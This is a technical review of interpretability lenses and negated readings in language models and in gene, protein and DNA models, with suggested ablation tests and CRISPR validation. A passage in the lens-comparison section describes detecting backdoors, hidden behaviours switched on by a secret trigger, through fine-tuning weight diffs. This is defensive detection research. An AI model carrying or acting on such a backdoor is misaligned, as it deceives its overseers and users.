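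*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors but not those for poetry and arithmetic. The review attributes the failures to possible mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On multi-step recall, swapping the final answer's direction worked better than swapping the intermediate answer's, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

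#### Negation under a linear lens

The J-lens has no bias, so J_l(−h_l) = −J_l h_l. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes each J-lens logit as the dot product of the state and a fixed direction for that token, divided by a positive number. Negating the state therefore exactly reverses the token ranking if the output head is an odd function, as with the logit lens.

| Lens | What the output head receives | After negating h |
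|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | −h |
| Tuned lens | A h + b | −A h + b |
| Jacobian lens | J h | −J h |

This exact reversal doesn't mean that −J h predicts what the model would do with −h. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as an approximation to the function f that turns an earlier state into the average of the final states that follow. The best straight-line fit to f is

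f(h) ≈ average of f + S (h − μ)

where μ is the average earlier state and S is a matrix of slopes. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals S. But the fit also contains a constant, average of f − Sμ, which the J-lens leaves out. That constant would keep its sign under negation, as the tuned lens's bias does. In Qwen3-8B, the errors of the approximation grew with distance from the output.

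The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that transformer states have a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A Jacobian is accurate only near the state where it is calculated, and an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. In four open models, they found that the average differed visibly from the individual matrices. Negating h changes it by −2h, twice the length of the state, which is far outside the range where a single Jacobian is reliable.

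It makes more sense to apply the lens to h − μ. The omitted constant then no longer matters, and the lens identifies outputs that this state makes less likely than an average state does. The z-score makes the same kind of comparison and can also be calculated from J-lens scores.

Ostrow and colleagues also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of J_l v is the product of three numbers: how strongly a change along v affects the final states, how consistent the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Effects that point in opposite directions in different contexts cancel out. Much suppression depends on context. For example, a model may make "beans" less likely only when an instruction forbids the word. Most texts contain no such instruction, so the J-lens could still give "beans" a high score when the word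 is forbidden. This would help to find a word that the model represents internally, but it would hide the suppression.

#### The failed replication on GPT-2

A 2026 attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium failed. The experimenter used 60 new prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were one rank apart at the remaining layer.

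A programming error is unlikely to explain this. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_l was replaced with the identity matrix, and the calculated Jacobians matched the effects of small changes to the network's states. Fitting the lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sample from the average improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

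The result is partly consistent with the original paper, in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token prediction. They base their case for it on intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 experiment didn't test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. However, the J-lens also did worse on the tokens one to five positions further ahead, which is stronger evidence against it because its average includes effects on later positions. Together, the results don't show whether the J-lens needs a larger model or only suits certain questions, but they do show that it isn't the better lens for every purpose.

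A lens can do well on a ranking test by ranking common tokens highly whatever its input. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

Negated readings can mislead because a lens that ignores its input will always rank the same rare tokens first. Counting how many different tokens rank first across a varied set of inputs is a quick way to detect this.

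Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, met a similar problem when they looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They decoded the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning into tokens. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely improved the word's rank in a list combined over all layers, because the same unrelated tokens scored highly in many layers.

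A refined version, the J++-lens, improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar states, then combines the averages with weights that can be negative. The result is a single matrix without a bias, so negating the state still reverses the list.

### The negative of a state need not mean the opposite

Scoring −h with a linear lens only reverses the token ranking, so it doesn't matter whether the model could ever produce −h. It does matter if someone takes −h to mean the opposite of h or runs it through the remaining layers.

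Hidden states don't vary symmetrically around zero. Suppose one entry averages 100, lies between 98 and 102 on every real input, and is 101 on the current input. Negating it gives −101, a value the model never produces. Reflecting the hidden state h around its average μ, by calculating 2μ − h, gives 99 for that entry, which is within its normal range.

Even this reflection can fail for a concept that is either present or absent. If a direction has strength 10 in 1% of inputs and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.1. Reflecting a state in which the concept is present gives −9.8, but the natural opposite of "present" is "absent", which is 0. Because only 0 and 10 occurred in training, the model may not have learned to process −9.8 in a meaningful way.

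Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built this asymmetry into their definition of the J-space, the part of a state that they describe with J-lens tokens. They approximate a state as a sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, none with a negative weight. Negating such a sum generally doesn't give another sum of this kind. The J-space part also accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the states, so negating a whole state mostly flips content that these tokens don't describe.

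#### One direction with four effects

The idea that −h means the opposite of h comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions, a longer vector means more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, are often consistent with it.

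Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples in common language models. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, when scaled to four different lengths. In another, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

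The logit lens can't distinguish the four behaviours. Normalisation discards a vector's length, so reading the steering vector on its own gives practically the same token list at all four lengths. If making a vector longer can change its effect completely, reversing it may not produce the opposite effect.

Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the experiments show that such cases exist but not how often they occur. Hewitt answers the possible objection that optimised vectors are less natural than averages of real states. He argues that averages in such high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Anyone using a negated reading therefore has to test in each case whether negating the vector has the opposite effect, for instance by adding the vector and its negative separately to the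 same state and comparing the outputs.

#### Vectors that steer but have no readable meaning

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which capture a task such as giving a word's plural. Nadaf computed each vector by taking a model's average state on prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracting its average state on prompts without examples, then added the vector to the state on new prompts. The study covered all 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models.

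In 10 combinations, the vector made the model perform the task, although the right answer wasn't readable with the logit lens at any layer of the unsteered model. The threshold for success was 10% accuracy for both steering and the lens, and a lens reading counted as correct if the right answer was among the top ten tokens. Only three combinations had a readable answer without successful steering. When Nadaf decoded the function vectors themselves, the tokens were incoherent even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy.

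Better decoders closed only some of the gaps. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each entry, closed one of 14. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of the ten original cases, and no decoder recovered it in the other five.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Steering usually counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, while the lens succeeded only if it ranked the right token highly at one position. Nadaf also applied the lens to states without the added vector, so the answer may not have been there yet. But on these tasks, even successful steering hardly changed the lens readings in Llama and Gemma models. This supports the view that the vectors carry instructions for later layers rather than the answers themselves.

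A component could write this kind of vector to make an output less likely. Negating the update would then return another incoherent list that doesn't include the suppressed output. An incoherent list is therefore no evidence against suppression, just as a readable one is not enough to establish it.

### Tests in order

A testable claim has the form "this component makes output Y less likely on this input." It is best to choose the component, output and input on one set of prompts and run the tests on another. The tests below start with those that take the least effort. They check only the model, so a claim about genes or proteins also has to pass tests against laboratory data.

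1. **Randomly initialised weights.** Run the same prompts and the same reading on several copies of the network with random weights. Then repeat this with random layers but the trained output head, which preserves the lengths of the rows. If Y comes out as high in the negated readings of these networks, or if readers who don't know which is which find their lists equally meaningful, the original reading is not evidence of learned suppression. If the claim is about fine-tuning, a better control is a model that received similar training without the behaviour in question. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for their backdoors, and two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be.

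2. **Average-state baseline.** Calculate Y's z-score over a reference set. If it is close to zero, Y scores about as low on other inputs, and the claim that this input triggers the suppression fails.

3. **Matched outputs.** Choose about 100 outputs that resemble Y in frequency, in the length of their centred rows and in how far they oppose the outputs the model is promoting. If Y's score lies in the middle of this group, its low score needs no special explanation. If Y was chosen in advance and has the lowest score of all 101, the chance of that happening at random is about 1%.

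4. **A second lens.** Repeat the baseline and the matching with a tuned lens or J-lens. A claim about an early layer fails if Y scores low under only one lens and there is no independent reason to trust that lens more. Agreement in the last few layers adds little, because all three lenses converge there on the model's own prediction.

5. **A changed input that should lift the suppression.** Remove the supposed reason for the suppression and keep everything else the same. If Y rises no more than its matched outputs, the proposed reason is wrong, provided that earlier layers still favour Y. Without that condition the test is unfair, since the change may also have removed the reason for predicting Y.

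6. **Ablation or patching.** Replace the component's update with its average, or with the update it computed on the changed input from step 5. If Y's logit doesn't rise relative to its matched outputs, or rises no more than after the same treatment of similar components, the claim that this component alone suppresses Y fails.

A forbidden word needs particular care in step 5, because the instruction that forbids it also mentions it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence and checked whether a concept named in the prompt appeared in the J-lens. Simply mentioning the concept was enough to make it appear on most trials. Its level was about the same when the model was told not to think about it, but well below that when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. A fair test therefore compares a prompt that forbids the word with both one that mentions it neutrally and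 one that leaves it out.

A negative result in step 6 doesn't show that nothing suppresses Y, because another component may take over. Suppose earlier components give Y a logit of 5, and two heads in successive layers each lower any value above 2 to exactly 2:

| | Y's logit | First head's contribution | Second head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| First head removed | 2 | – | −3 |
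| Second head removed | 2 | −3 | – |
| Both heads removed | 5 | – | – |

Together the two heads lower Y by 3, but removing either one alone has no effect. This is an extreme form of the self-repair that occurs between two of GPT-2 small's suppressing heads.

The backup is visible in the direct contributions, because the second head's contribution changes from 0 to −3 when the first head is missing. Researchers can record how every later component's contribution to Y changes after an ablation, then also remove the components that compensate. This is more practical than testing every combination, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups. If Y still doesn't rise after the whole group is removed, and the changed input in step 5 also made no difference, little evidence remains for the claim.

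## Reading gene, protein and DNA models

A biological model's outputs may be genes, amino acids or DNA bases, and some models predict a number instead of scoring a list. What a negated reading returns depends on which of these the model learned to produce. Four well-known models cover the main cases:

| Model | Token | Prediction | Output head | Negated reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | A gene | The gene at a hidden rank | BERT-style, over about 20,000 genes | Genes that fit the rank worst |
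| scGPT | A gene with its expression value | A hidden value | Produces a number | No list of genes |
| ESM-2 | An amino acid | A hidden amino acid | BERT-style, over about 20 amino acids | A reordered list of amino acids |
| Evo 2 | A DNA base | The next base | Normalisation and unembedding matrix | The four bases in reverse order |

### Geneformer fills in missing genes

A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in individual cells. The Geneformer model learns from these counts. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained its newer versions on about 104 million human cells.

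The model's input for each cell is a ranked list of genes rather than their counts. The encoding divides each gene's expression by that gene's usual level (the median over all training cells that express it) and lists the genes from the highest result to the lowest. Suppose a gene that is active in nearly all cells has a level of 40 and a usual level of 50, while a gene that controls other genes has a level of 4 and a usual level of 1. The scaled values are 0.8 and 4, so the controlling gene ranks higher. The list omits undetected genes and can hold up to 4,096 genes, which is enough for 93% of the cells.

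Training hides 15% of the genes in each list, and the model must predict which of 20,271 genes belongs at each hidden rank. Guessing the most common gene at that rank is almost always wrong. Geneformer did significantly better after training on a tenth of the data, so its predictions draw on the other genes in the cell.

The instructions for TDC's *Geneformer* load the model as a masked model from Hugging Face's Transformers library, and *scPRINT*, which compares several single-cell models, calls it a BERT model. If Geneformer uses the library's standard BERT head unchanged, with the ReLU activation that Chen and colleagues list, negating the hidden state won't simply reverse the gene ranking, because the head has a nonlinear layer. This is an inference from the model class. Averaging the scores of a state and its negative would check it on the actual weights.

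BERT also normalises the running total after each addition, whereas GPT-2 leaves it unnormalised until the end. Each LayerNorm in BERT therefore rescales what earlier components added, so the last hidden state is not a plain sum of updates. This makes it harder to calculate a component's direct contribution to a gene's score. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens are meant mainly for models that normalise the way GPT-2 does.

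### scGPT predicts expression values

scGPT receives gene names together with their expression values. Training hides some of the values but keeps the names, and the model fills in the numbers. The forum post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* compares this to masked language modelling, with expression levels in the role of token identities. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* scores scGPT's predictions by mean squared error, the measure that its developers used in training. The head has no row for each gene that one could compare with the hidden state.

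A newer model, scTAT, illustrates the difference. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) describes two of its heads. One combines the context for a hidden gene with a gene query, a learned vector that stands for that gene. The other combines a gene query with a summary of the whole cell. Both heads take the gene's identity as input and output an expression value.

When a linear head predicts a gene's expression from the hidden state, negating the state gives another value for the same gene. For example, if the state contributes 2 and the bias adds 1, the predicted expression is 3. Negating the state changes the prediction to −1, but gene expression cannot be negative.

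One could get a list of genes with unusually low predicted expression from scGPT by querying it for every gene and comparing each predicted value with the same gene's prediction in an average cell. This requires no negation. One could also train a classifier to name genes from hidden states, but its lists would reflect the classifier as well as the model. Both approaches are suggestions rather than established methods.

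### ESM-2 and Evo 2 have very short lists

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. ESM-2 predicts masked amino acids in a chain. Its public code uses a head like BERT's, with GELU and output biases, so negating the hidden state need not exactly reverse the ranking of amino acids.

Evo 2 is a DNA model. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) describes its one-billion-parameter version as a next-token model that treats each base (A, C, G or T) as a token. Goodfire's *interpreting evo 2* distinguishes its transformer layers from its StripedHyena layers, which use convolutions instead of attention, so the model is only partly a transformer. The head in its public code appears to have no nonlinear layer. If so, negating the hidden state exactly reverses the model's ranking of the bases.

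The lists of bases and amino acids are short enough to print every score, so negation isn't needed to see the lowest ones. Chance also matters much more with short lists. A base picked at random has a 25% chance of ranking first in the negated reading, and an amino acid has a 5% chance. For a gene in Geneformer, the chance of ranking even in the top ten is about 1 in 2,000.

A short list also shows very little of the hidden state. Subtracting the average leaves only three independent numbers in the four base scores and 19 in the 20 amino acid scores. The state has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a reading over bases or amino acids, negated or not, misses nearly everything the state represents about a DNA or protein sequence.

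The base ranking may also follow the overall composition of the DNA. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Evo 2 1B's log-likelihood for a sequence correlated at 0.961 with the sequence's share of A and T. A model with this tendency will probably put C or G at the top of many negated readings, whatever the sequence does in a cell.

### Six explanations for a "suppressed gene"

The gene names in Geneformer's outputs make its negated reading the easiest to overinterpret, since nearly every gene should score low at any hidden rank. Suppose sequencing detected 3,000 of the vocabulary's 20,271 genes in a cell, and training hides 450 of those 3,000. Only the 450 hidden genes, 2.2% of the vocabulary, could be right at any hidden rank. Undetected genes make up 85%, so a random list of genes would consist mostly of genes that seem silent in this cell.

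A gene near the top of the negated reading may have any of these explanations:

1. The gene is absent from the cell's data. Chen and colleagues point out that the model can learn from a gene's absence although the input never states that its expression is zero. The cell may not express the gene, or sequencing may have missed it. In the 7% of cells with too many genes for the list, the encoding may also have cut it off. The original counts show whether sequencing detected it.
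2. The model expects the gene at another rank. A gene that usually sits around rank 2,000 can score very low at rank 10. Reading its score at several hidden ranks would reveal this.
3. The gene is already visible elsewhere in the list. Each gene appears only once, so a visible gene can't be the hidden one. The model could learn to lower its score, much as some heads in the digit-grid model lower a digit that is already in the column. If so, hiding the visible copy as well should raise the gene's score.
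4. The gene is rare in the training data, in which case its z-score over a reference set of cells would be close to zero.
5. A component lowers the gene's score. Establishing this requires an ablation or patching experiment.
6. The cell represses the gene, which means that a molecule in the cell lowers its expression. Only experiments on cells can establish this.

These explanations follow from the encoding, but how often each applies is untested, and more than one can be true at once. If a cell represses a gene completely, the gene is missing from the input, just as it would be if nothing had ever activated it. If the cell represses the gene only partially, sequencing may still detect it, and the encoding will place it far down the list. The gene could then score low at rank 10 because the model predicts it further down the list or because it already appears there in the input.

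A component that lowers the scores of visible genes would be suppressing them inside the model. It would do so because of the rule that no gene appears twice, and it would affect strongly expressed genes as much as repressed ones.

### Low scores in protein models

Researchers have applied lenses to protein models mainly to find where in the network a prediction forms. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 models from seven families, including ESM-2. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and compared its readings with the final predictions for 40 proteins. The readings moved closer to the final predictions in later layers. Across the families, the lens's top amino acid often matched the model's final top prediction well before the last layer, which suggests that later layers mostly adjust the model's confidence. In the larger ESM-2 models,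 however, agreement on the top amino acid rose most in the final layers.

They also ran each layer's hidden state through the model's usual head to predict the effects of mutations, then compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In ESM-2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the predictions improved little in the first half of the network, were strong by the middle layers, and levelled off towards the end. In ESM-3, a related model that also takes protein structure as input, they improved mostly after the first 60% of the layers. A negated reading from an early layer of these models would therefore come from a state that predicts mutation effects poorly.

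A study of a very small ESM-2 model shows how an amino acid can fail to be the top prediction without any drop in its own score. Cells start nearly all proteins with methionine. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) hid the first amino acid of 500 proteins that begin with a different one, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. An attention head in the last layer produces this preference by retrieving a signal from the marker at the start of the sequence.

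They then gave the model a hidden first position followed by a chain of alanines. As the chain grew, methionine's logit stayed roughly constant while alanine's rose, pushing methionine into second place at nine or ten alanines.

In Jedryszek and Crook's tests, the full model never predicted methionine at positions inside a protein. When they kept only the components that produce the methionine signal, the model predicted it at 41% of inner positions. Removing the rest of the network therefore makes methionine more likely, which is causal suppression in the broad sense. They attribute this to competition rather than inhibition within the methionine circuit, but they have yet to identify the competing components, some of which could also lower methionine's logit directly. The retrieving head also attends much less to the start marker at inner positions, so methionine gets less support there.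 If a negated reading ranked methionine first at such a position, it would not show which of these causes was responsible.

Protein models also contain components that lower the correct answer's score. Many proteins contain two copies of the same segment, sometimes with a few differences. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in such a repeat and studied how ESM-3 and the related model ESM-C recover it. Both models were right more than 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% of the time when they differed.

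To find the components involved, the researchers replaced the amino acids in the other copy with similar ones and estimated how each component's change in activity affected the probability of the right answer. In ESM-3, about 17% of the components were enough to preserve at least 85% of the performance on inexact repeats. The work proceeds in three stages:

1. Early attention heads look at positions a fixed distance away, and early neurons respond to particular amino acids or groups of similar ones.
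2. In the middle layers, a few induction heads find the matching position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there.
3. Feed-forward layers near the end adjust the scores.

Applying the logit lens to each group's updates showed that the induction heads were the first attention heads to directly promote the right amino acid. The last feed-forward layer seemed to lower confidence in it. Neurons that respond to repeats also often made the right amino acid less likely. This last finding rests on gradient-based estimates averaged over groups of neurons, so it doesn't establish that any particular neuron suppresses the answer.

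Pomerants and colleagues analysed only examples that the models got right, so negating the last hidden state would probably miss this lowering, as it does with the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

### When Evo 2's hidden states settle

*GDTR*, by Cho, Kang and colleagues, applies a lens to DNA that compares each layer's hidden state with the final normalised state, rather than scoring the bases. The settling depth is the first layer at which the two states agree stably. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, splice sites, which mark where the cell cuts non-coding stretches out of an RNA copy, settle about two layers earlier than other positions within genes.

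The effect size, d, was −0.43 (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). The two groups overlap heavily. If both followed normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen splice site would settle earlier than a randomly chosen comparison position about 62% of the time. Sequences resembling enhancers, which increase gene activity, showed a smaller shift of −0.19.

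Cho and colleagues also edited the DNA. Changing the two bases at the core of a splice site made the model's prediction settle later. Shuffling the surrounding sequence while keeping those two bases made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. The model therefore seems to recognise the short motif and combine it with its surroundings in separate steps.

Negating both states doesn't change the distance or angle between them, so negation adds nothing to this measure. Settling depth shows when the state stopped changing much, but not whether a component raised or lowered a base's score.

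### Tracing links between features in Geneformer and scGPT

The most extensive causal work on single-cell models avoids the output head altogether. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, traced links between sparse autoencoder features, many of which are most active on genes from a known biological process. The tracing has four steps:

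1. Run a cell through the model and record the features at every layer under study.
2. Set one feature to zero at its own layer and run the later layers again.
3. Measure how much each later feature changes, and repeat this for 200 cells.
4. Record a link if the average change exceeds half its standard deviation across cells (|d| > 0.5) and has the same direction in more than 70% of them.

The experiments used cells from the leukaemia line K562 and a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells. To test for biological meaning, Kendiukhov checked whether the two features in a link shared a term in databases of biological processes and gene interactions. Shuffling the terms among features in the same layer gave the proportion of links expected to share a term by chance.

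| Model, cells and autoencoder training data | Links | "Inhibitory" links | Links with a shared term | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562, K562 only | 52,116 | 80.1% | 52.4% | 8.5% |
| Geneformer, K562, several tissues | 8,298 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 23.4% |
| Geneformer, mixed cells, several tissues | 5,098 | 89.4% | 68.1% | 23.4% |
| scGPT, mixed cells, several tissues | 31,380 | 65.5% | 50.9% | 12.3% |

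The overlap with known biology is well above chance, but the choice of features inflates it. Kendiukhov picked 90 to 120 starting features per condition for their clear biological labels. With 20 randomly chosen features, the overlap in the first condition fell from 52.4% to 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another, still about three times the chance level. The two models also linked 1,142 of the same pairs of biological processes in the same order, compared with about 107 expected by chance.

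In another check, Kendiukhov's preprint *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares the later features affected by an ablation with a separate list of features that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov reports that 91% to 95% of the affected features also appear in the list, and takes this as support for both methods. The overlap is weak evidence, because the lists contain between 4,101 and 4,369 of the 4,608 features in a layer, or 89% to 95%, so features chosen at random would overlap with them almost as much.

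### What "inhibitory" means here

Kendiukhov calls a link between two features "inhibitory" if removing the first weakens the later one, which means that the first supports the later one in the intact model. This is the opposite of the word's usual meaning and of how Pomerants and colleagues use it, for neurons that make the right amino acid less likely. The links that resemble suppression are the ones Kendiukhov calls "excitatory", in which removing a feature strengthens a later one. These make up 10.6% to 34.5% of all links.

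One of the strongest links (d = −5.98) runs from a feature labelled "DNA damage response" to one for unwinding DNA during replication. The negative sign means that removing the damage feature weakens the replication feature. The term can easily mislead here, because DNA damage can halt replication in a cell, and the negative sign seems to show that effect. A simpler explanation would be that dividing cells often use both sets of genes, so the model treats one as evidence for the other, but the tracing doesn't test this.

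Kendiukhov explains the dominance of these links by dependence: later features need the information that earlier ones carry. Several other explanations are possible.

The hidden state could create many such links, because part of what a feature adds at layer 5 remains at layer 10. Removing the feature weakens any later feature that reads the same direction, even if no component in between processed what it added. Some of the preprint's examples fit this explanation, such as a layer 5 feature for DNA metabolism that supports features with the same label at layers 6 and 10.

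Normalisation would tend to produce the opposite sign. For example, if it scales the state (3, 4) to length 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1), so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1. Normalisation could therefore explain some of the excitatory links even if no component suppresses anything.

The autoencoders may also bias the results towards inhibitory links. They keep only the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, so when one feature drops out, another can take its place. If the same feature drops out in most cells but its replacement varies from cell to cell, the method would record the decrease, which passes the 70% threshold, but miss many of the increases, which don't.

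Features might also compete with one another. In the preprint, Kendiukhov attributes scGPT's larger share of excitatory links to its features suppressing each other more often than Geneformer's do. But scGPT's autoencoders have only 2,048 features per layer, so replacement features come from a smaller pool and may be more consistent. The number of features also affects a comparison in the published version, where scGPT's average effect is 1.40 against Geneformer's 1.05 but falls to 0.62 after adjusting for the number of features.

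Finally, the pattern could come from biology, since genes that work together often rise and fall together. Kendiukhov found that correlations in expression between the features' main genes explained less than 1% of the variation in link strength. This counts against the idea that the links merely copy pairwise correlations, but the result doesn't cover the links' sign. Repression in cells is a poor explanation for inhibitory dominance, because the links labelled inhibitory represent support. Experiments on cells are needed to test whether any of the links match gene regulation.

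The share of inhibitory links stayed near 80% when Kendiukhov changed the autoencoder's training data. It was also unchanged with randomly chosen features, which rules out the choice of well-labelled features as the cause. But all four conditions used the same type of autoencoder, so comparing them can't rule out an effect of sparse coding. A direct test would repeat the tracing with a different type of autoencoder. Repeating it on an untrained network would show how much of the inhibition comes from the way hidden states carry information forward.

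### Redundancy in Geneformer

A follow-up study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced all 4,065 active features at layer 5 of Geneformer to three later layers, using 20 cells, and found 1,393,850 links. The paper calls this a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 links it attributes to 30 features in the earlier study, but those links came from 120 features in four layers. For layer 5 features, the number of links per feature per later layer hardly changed. It was about 116 in the earlier study (1,389 links over 12 layers) and about 114 in the follow-up (343 links over three layers).

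The claim of redundancy comes from removing several features at once. Kendiukhov divided the effect of removing them together by the sum of their separate effects. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological process. If removing either of two features lowers a third feature by 1, removing both would lower it by about 1.5 instead of 2. In tests of eight groups of three, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%.

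Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry overlapping copies of the same information, and that the model has no logic gates that require several features at once. Neither conclusion follows from a low ratio. Suppose a later feature has a strength of 1 and depends on features A and B in one of three ways:

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint effect compared with the sum |
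|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | Larger |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Equal |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | Half |

If A and B were backups for each other, like the two suppressing heads, their joint effect would be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov almost never saw this. A gate that needs both features gives a ratio of 0.5, so the low ratios are consistent with such gates, and also with the earlier paper's view that later features depend on earlier ones.

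A low ratio can also arise because an autoencoder feature can't fall below zero. If a later feature has a strength of 1.5 and removing any one earlier feature lowers it by 1, removing two can lower it by only 1.5 instead of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.75. Removing three gives 0.5. The measured values are close enough to these to justify testing for a floor effect, for example by looking only at later features that stay well above zero after every removal.

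In the same paper, Kendiukhov also measured directly how features affect the model's output, multiplying the activity of 14 features by two or five and recording the change in each gene's logit. Strengthening a layer 0 feature labelled as amino acid transport, for instance, raised the logit of *CCL3*, a gene involved in inflammation, and lowered the logits of genes for structural proteins. The paper calls these genes "upregulated" and "downregulated", although only the model's logits changed.

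Each gene's score is compared with its own score in the same cell, at the same rank and with the same visible genes. A gene's rarity, its absence from the data or its usual rank can put it at the top of a negated reading, but none of these alone can explain a drop in this comparison. Multiplying a feature by five may still push the hidden state outside its normal range, so a smaller change or an ablation would be a useful check.

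## Testing a reading against biological evidence

Ablation or patching can support the claim that a model suppresses gene G in a given context, but the claim that a cell represses G needs biological evidence. Low expression alone doesn't establish repression, since G may lack an activator. The best evidence comes from removing the suspected repressor from living cells and checking whether G's expression rises.

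Biologists can do this on a large scale with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi). A guide RNA leads a form of the protein Cas9 that cannot cut DNA to the start of a chosen gene, where it blocks the cell from copying that gene into RNA. The resulting fall in expression is called a knockdown. Perturb-seq combines many knockdowns with single-cell sequencing, which identifies the guide in each cell and measures the expression of the cell's other genes.

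Such experiments are the main reason to test interpretability methods on biological models, because tests on cultured cells can show that a claim about gene regulation is wrong. When a lens seems to find a suppressed word in a language model, researchers usually have nothing outside the model to check it against, unless they gave the model the secret themselves.

### Six levels of evidence

It helps to rank findings about a biological model on six levels:

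| Level | What a study shows | Example for repression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can decode a biological property from the model | Repressed genes rank higher in a negated reading than other genes |
| 2 | An internal feature has a coherent biological meaning | A feature responds mainly to genes that one regulator represses |
| 3 | The finding adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | The ranking predicts repression better than expression level does |
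| 4 | Intervening on the feature changes the model's computation | Removing the feature raises those genes' scores |
| 5 | The result carries over to other data, models or species, or works as a tool without the model | The predictions hold in new cell types |
| 6 | The model predicts an unknown biological fact, and a new experiment confirms it | A knockdown raises genes that nobody knew the regulator repressed |

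Without a comparison, a negated reading is only a list of genes that the model scores low. It doesn't reach level 1 because it doesn't show that the low scores track anything in the cell. It reaches level 1 if repressed genes rank higher in the list than other genes, though low expression alone may explain that ranking.

The checks that need no biological data can establish level 4 without testing level 3. For example, a component in Geneformer may lower a gene's score only because the gene already appears elsewhere in the input.

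### Attention scores and knockdowns

The closest tests so far concern other ways of reading the same models. Researchers have often treated high attention from gene A to gene B as a sign that A regulates B. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, examined this practice in Geneformer and scGPT with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The study tests separately whether attention scores recover regulatory links already listed in databases and whether they predict which genes change after a knockdown.

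For the second question, Kendiukhov used a CRISPRi screen of more than 640,000 K562 leukaemia cells. For each knockdown, each method ranked the other genes. Kendiukhov scored each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Basis of the ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention in layer 13 | 0.704 |
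| Correlation in expression with the silenced gene | 0.703 |
| A single property of each gene (variance, mean expression or how often sequencing misses it) | 0.81–0.88 |
| All three properties together | 0.895 |

Adding attention to the three properties lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. The properties contain no information about the silenced gene, so variance gives the same ranking for every knockdown. Variance still predicts well because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others. For the same reason, a negated reading that returns much the same genes for every cell could do well on this kind of test.

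In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention scored much higher than correlation (0.747 against 0.658). But the three gene properties together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that by only 0.0001.

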